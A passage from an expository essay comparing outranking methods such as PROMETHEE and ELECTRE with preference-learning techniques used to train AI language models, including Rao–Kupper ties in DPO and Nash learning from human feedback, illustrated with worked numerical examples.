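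The order changes if the two criteria have different functions. Suppose any lead in research counts fully, while teaching keeps the original function. A+ is then preferred to A to degree 0.5 instead of 0.0625. A's net flow falls to −0.167 while B's stays at −0.021, so B ranks above A. Making the method more sensitive to research hurts A, whose strength is research, because A+ is nearly identical to A but slightly better at research.

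Flachs and De Smet (2026), in *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs*, rewrite the net flow so that a standard optimization program can search over all weights and preference functions at once. On one existing dataset, they found that any option could come first with the weights unchanged if the preference functions could vary freely. They treat this as a best case for exploring what is possible, and suggest limiting how far the functions may move. Still, a department that debates its weights but accepts the software's default preference functions may be overlooking the more important choice.

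### What the developers answer

Dejaegere, Boujelben and De Smet (2022) regard the influence of other options as part of the method. They show that net flow combines a direct comparison of two options with a comparison of how each does against all the others. For A+ and B, the direct part contributes nothing, so the whole difference of 0.042 comes from the comparisons with A and B+.

Dejaegere (2022), a doctoral thesis, argues that incomparability in PROMETHEE I does not match what people generally mean by the word. The table of menus supports this, since A+ and B go from tied to unranked to ranked while their own scores stay the same. Dejaegere and De Smet (2023) propose a replacement, PROMETHEE γ, that compares the options' net flows one criterion at a time. This reveals the conflict between A+ and B, because the net flow of A+ is 1.38 higher than that of B on research and 1.29 lower on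 teaching, differences that nearly cancel when added together.

Coquelet, Dejaegere and De Smet (2025), in *Evaluating the Promethee ii Ranking Quality*, measure how much information is lost this way. Their index is the share of the total pairwise preference that could be cancelled without changing any net flow. For practical reasons, they cancel only opposing preferences between the same two options, not longer cycles. In the table of four candidates, the degrees add up to 4.125, of which 4 cancels, so the index is 0.97.

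The index was much lower for real data, at 0.03 for the indicators behind the Human Development Report, 0.18 for a world university ranking and 0.46 for the World Happiness Report. Rankings with a high index also tended to be less stable. According to a known bound, which can overstate the risk, a third option could cause 23 per cent of the options in the human development data to change places with another, compared with 65 per cent in the happiness data. A user could therefore check the index before trusting a ranking, although Coquelet and colleagues do not say what value is too high.

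Figueira and other developers of ELECTRE think it natural for rankings based on pairwise comparisons to depend on which options are present. If adding an option reverses the order of two others, they say, the comparison between those two was not robust. They see no reason to require transitive indifference, and cite Luce's 1956 paper. They also do not require transitive preference, because majorities of criteria can form a cycle just as majorities of voters can. They deny that there is a true ranking for the software to discover, or that the weights and thresholds have true values. In their view, the analyst works out the weights and thresholds with the client to help the client think.

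This defence is reasonable if an analyst uses the tool in conversation with a client. An analyst who knows that A+ ranks above B only because of the other applicants can explain that to the client. The defence is much weaker if a department hires whoever comes first. It also does not explain why the last step should rank A+ and B at all, when the degrees from the earlier step already describe the conflict.

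### A threshold for ties between answers

Training AI language models usually involves no analyst to interpret close comparisons. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes the common procedure. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, does not allow for ties. It treats the chance that an annotator prefers one answer as the logistic function of that answer's score minus the other's, the same function that gave degrees of betterness earlier.

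In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold to this model. They reasoned, much as Luce had, that judges cannot always perceive a small difference. If d is one answer's lead over another and α is the threshold, the probabilities are as follows.

- The first answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(α − d)).
- The second wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(α + d)).
- Otherwise they tie.

With α = ln 3 (about 1.10), two answers with equal scores tie half the time, and each wins a quarter of the time. A tie is the most likely result whenever the scores differ by less than ln(7/3), about 0.85. The relation "x's most likely result against y is a win" is therefore a semiorder with that threshold.

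Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, applied this model to language models. Developers often discard ties, and Chen and colleagues note that Meta discarded pairs of similar answers when it trained Llama 3. They worked with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Instead, an answer's reward depends on how much more likely the language model is to give it than before training.

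In one experiment, a model produced 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, and each translation was scored automatically for quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The experiment then tested whether the trained models' rewards could distinguish clear pairs from tied ones on new sentences.

| Training | Clear pairs labelled correctly | Tied pairs labelled correctly | Overall |
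|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| DPO with Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

When trained without ties, the model usually strongly preferred one of two translations of almost the same quality. The difference in reward for tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, which fell to 1.3 with the Rao–Kupper model. Adding ties to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. With the Rao–Kupper model, they were about as good as without ties, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point. Results for summaries were similar. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) makes a similar change to the training of reward models.

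These are real gains, but the tied translations are more like Luce's neighbouring cups of coffee than like two careers, because they tied by scoring nearly the same on a single measure of quality. The experiment did not test answers that are hard to compare because they are good in different ways.

### One number per answer

Suppose a model can give a brief answer with a spelling mistake (A), the same answer with the mistake corrected (A+), or a long, thorough answer (B). Annotators always prefer A+ to A and always call B a tie with either one, which is the single improvement pattern. If they make each comparison equally often, the scores that best fit the Rao–Kupper model with α = ln 3 are −0.9 for A, 0 for B and 0.9 for A+.

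Labelling A+ and B a tie therefore does not give them equal rewards. Because B ties with both brief answers, the model fits best when B's reward is halfway between theirs. Although every annotator called A+ and B a tie, the fitted model puts the probability that A+ beats B at 45 per cent and the probability of a tie at 43 per cent.

Training then magnifies the difference. The standard objective is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, a lead of 0.9 in reward multiplies the odds of giving A+ rather than B by e^(0.9/β). If the original model gave both equally often, the new odds are about 2.5 to 1 when β is 1, and about 8,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. Chen and colleagues used both values of β. At 0.1, the trained model would almost never give the thorough answer, although no annotator had preferred the brief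 one.

Suppose the comparisons also include B+, a slightly improved version of the thorough answer, and the labels follow the two-way improvement pattern. Annotators then call A+ against B and B+ against A ties, but say that A+ beats A and B+ beats B. Whatever the scores, the leads of A+ over B and B+ over A have the same sum as the leads of A+ over A and B+ over B, so no threshold can separate the ties from the wins. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives A+ and B+ the same score and gives A and B a shared score 1.27 lower. This is the PROMETHEE II ranking again, and it makes A+ exactly as likely to beat B as to beat A.

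A threshold that varies from pair to pair would solve part of the problem. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) uses a generalized Rao–Kupper model with such thresholds to rank recommendation systems from synthetic preferences. This kind of model can have a low threshold between two versions of the brief answer and a high one between brief and thorough answers, so it can predict all the labels. But each option still has a single average strength, and anyone who ranks or trains by that number discards the thresholds, including those that would have shown that two options were unranked.

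### A mixture that nothing beats

Another approach uses preferences between pairs rather than scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the usual models impose transitivity on human feedback, which may contain cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from a general probability that one answer is preferred to another. These probabilities form a fuzzy preference relation in which the two degrees for each pair add to 1.

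*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) turns such a relation into a game. Two players each choose how often to give each possible answer, and each tries to give an answer that people prefer to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium strategy is a mixture of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time.

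The earlier cycle of three candidates shows the difference. C beats D, D beats E and E beats C, each with probability 2/3. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives all three the same score. Maximizing that score permits any mixture, including always choosing C, which loses to E two thirds of the time. The only Nash equilibrium is to choose each candidate with probability 1/3. Against this mixture, C faces itself, D and E equally often, so it wins with probability (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2. The same holds for D and E.

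The method also treats the tied answers better. If we count a tie as half a win for each side, A+ beats A every time and is even with B. Any mixture that includes A loses to A+ more than half the time, so no equilibrium includes A. Every mixture of A+ and B is an equilibrium, which is what maximality permits. A weak penalty for moving away from the original model then keeps A+ and B in nearly their original proportions. Unlike with a single reward, the low quality of A does not count against B.

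Finding an equilibrium is harder than maximizing a score, because a model that trains against copies of itself can keep changing its strategy in response to its own last change. To address this, Munos and colleagues train the model against a blend of its current and initial versions. They prove that in a simplified setting the final version reaches the equilibrium of the game with a penalty, and they tested related methods on summarizing text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a simple form of self-play may be unstable. Its remedy, Nash Prox, keeps each round of updates close to the previous round's result. The paper proves that the final version converges with high probability and applies the method to large language models.

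Nash learning still treats two answers that nobody can rank as if they were identical, since in both cases each answer is preferred half the time. When only two answers are available and there is no penalty, a bare majority decides which one the model gives. If A+ beats B 51 per cent of the time, any mixture that includes B loses to A+ more than half the time, so the only equilibrium is always to give A+, the same result as a cut at one half. With a penalty, the model can mix the two answers, but the proportions depend on how large the developer makes the penalty and on how often the original model gave each answer.
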